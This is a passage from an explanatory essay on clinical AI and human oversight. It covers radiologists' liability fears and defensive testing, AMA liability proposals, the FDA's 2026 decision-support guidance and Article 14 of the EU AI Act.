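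Whether following every flag is defensive medicine depends partly on the radiologist's skill. In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of 10,000 scans show a bleed. The software correctly flags 90 of those, and it also flags 5% of the 9,900 scans without a bleed, which is 495 false flags. One radiologist agrees with 80 of the 90 correct flags and rejects 450 of the false ones. Of the 460 flags this radiologist rejects, ten (2.2%) mark a real bleed, so a follow-up scan for all 460 is reasonable caution.

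A more skilled colleague agrees with 84 of the correct flags and rejects the same 450 false ones. Only six (1.3%) of the 456 flags this colleague rejects mark a bleed. Scanning all of those patients would do more harm than good by this standard, because it would take 450 needless scans to find six bleeds. The colleague might order the scans anyway, because each rejected flag could become evidence in court.

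Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on both mock-jury studies, argues in Penn State's account that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the same worry from Bernstein. The prediction is plausible, but the mock-jury studies measured how people assign blame, so they don't show whether doctors order more tests.

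### Complying without believing

A doctor may order a scan for legal reasons even when certain that the AI's flag is wrong. This is not automation bias, because the doctor has judged the AI's evidence correctly and is responding to the legal risk of disagreeing with it. The surgical resident in the trauma experiment who admitted to being "more afraid" to contradict an AI may have been describing fear of liability, a junior doctor's ordinary self-doubt, or both.

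Automation bias and fear of liability are hard to tell apart by watching what doctors do. When Turkish emergency doctors asked for a CT scan after an AI flagged a collapsed lung they had missed, they may have believed the AI, wanted to rule the problem out, or not wanted to be the person who ignored it. An experiment could separate these motives by asking doctors to estimate the probability of disease before and after the flag, and by telling half of them that the hospital would delete the flag afterwards. If the estimates stayed the same but doctors ordered fewer tests when they expected the flag to be deleted, the motive would be fear of liability.

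Teaching doctors about an AI's mistakes won't help those who already doubt it and comply anyway. The remedy for them would be legal protection, which won't help doctors who sincerely believe a wrong answer.

### Who should be liable

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to be held responsible for harmful errors made by products they require doctors to use.

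The month before, the AMA had published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a customer cover a vendor's legal costs. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

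The AMA's best example is a plausible treatment recommendation that an AI has based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician sees the recommendation but may be unable to check the data behind it. The developer or the hospital could prevent that error far more easily than the physician could.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University argued in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as controlling the technology. They noted that people consistently considered physicians more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. The mock-jury studies fit this description only partly, because participants could blame only the radiologist.

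There is also a case for keeping physicians responsible, since they can examine the patient, know things the software doesn't, and are often the last people able to stop a mistake. A doctor who can't be sued for following bad advice has less reason to check it. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, one panellist said that physicians using AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", and that developers should therefore have to tell them exactly what their tools can do.

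The AMA's policies are in tension. In June 2026 it resolved that AI should assist physicians and remain under their oversight, but physicians who insist on the final decision will find it harder to argue that someone else should pay when that decision is wrong. The two positions are compatible if physicians are liable only for errors they were able to check for. A physician would then be liable for accepting ten times the normal dose of a familiar drug, and a vendor would be liable for a recommendation that used last year's test results without any indication that it had.

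A liability shield that protected doctors who followed wrong AI advice, but not doctors who overruled correct advice, would make disagreeing with the AI riskier by comparison. To avoid this, the shield would also have to cover careful disagreement, for example when a doctor had recorded a reason for overruling the AI.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well AI systems perform. But AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

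### The American test of whether a doctor can check

American regulation also depends on clinicians being able to check recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software that meets four conditions is not a medical device, so its makers don't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes how the agency interprets these conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and must support a clinician's decision without replacing it. The clinician must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

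Software that reads scans fails the first condition, so it counts as a device even if a radiologist can easily check its results. The fourth condition matters most for tools that work from text and records.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January (Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). The main change for hurried clinicians concerns software for time-critical decisions, which the 2022 guidance had excluded under the third condition. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency moved time pressure to the fourth condition, reasoning that a clinician with too little time may not be able to review the basis for the advice.

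In Covington's view, the overall approach is unchanged. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes, for example, that the FDA still treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device. The National Law Review adds that the agency will also consider how automated the software is. But the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". An emergency doctor might use the same program for a patient who is collapsing and for one who can safely wait until morning.

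The evidence that time pressure makes doctors worse at judging advice is weaker than the rule implies, since neither the pathology experiment nor the trauma experiment established it. The rule is still a sensible precaution, because doctors need time to check advice whether or not time pressure impairs their judgement. But by that argument the rule is too narrow, since a GP in a routine visit may have no more time to check an answer than an emergency doctor.

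The fourth condition also concerns whether a clinician can review the basis for advice, not whether the review catches bad advice. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment could read the passages that the AI cited, but they still often abandoned right answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Software can therefore let clinicians review the basis for its advice and still mislead them.

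The intensive care physicians who rejected unsafe doses in simulation seem to have relied on their own knowledge of normal doses. That kind of check depends on the doctor's expertise rather than on anything the manufacturer displays.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly names automation bias. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

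These duties do not yet apply. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment, which include most diagnostic software. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, such as those that triage emergency patients. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for medical use may fall outside both groups, even if doctors consult it every day.

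The trial of physicians trained in AI in Pakistan and Vicente and Matute's experiments on warnings suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The article's other requirements may help more, particularly if developers show how often the system errs on patients like the current one.

Article 14 also has no matching provision about dismissing correct advice, although underreliance was the more common failure in several experiments and in the Nairobi clinics. A hospital that trained its staff only to be suspicious of AI advice could comply with the article's wording and make underreliance worse.

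The right to disregard an output is also less useful if exercising it is legally risky. A European radiologist with the authority to overrule a flag may still hesitate, though the mock-jury results come from Americans and most European countries don't use juries in malpractice cases. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% expected the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it.

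Regulators could test oversight more directly by requiring manufacturers to measure it. Clinicians would record their own judgement on cases with known answers before using the product, and the manufacturer would report how often they accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. If the product is wrong 5% of the time, observing 100 responses to wrong advice would take about 2,000 readings. Planting extra errors would reduce that number, but might make clinicians more suspicious than they are at work.
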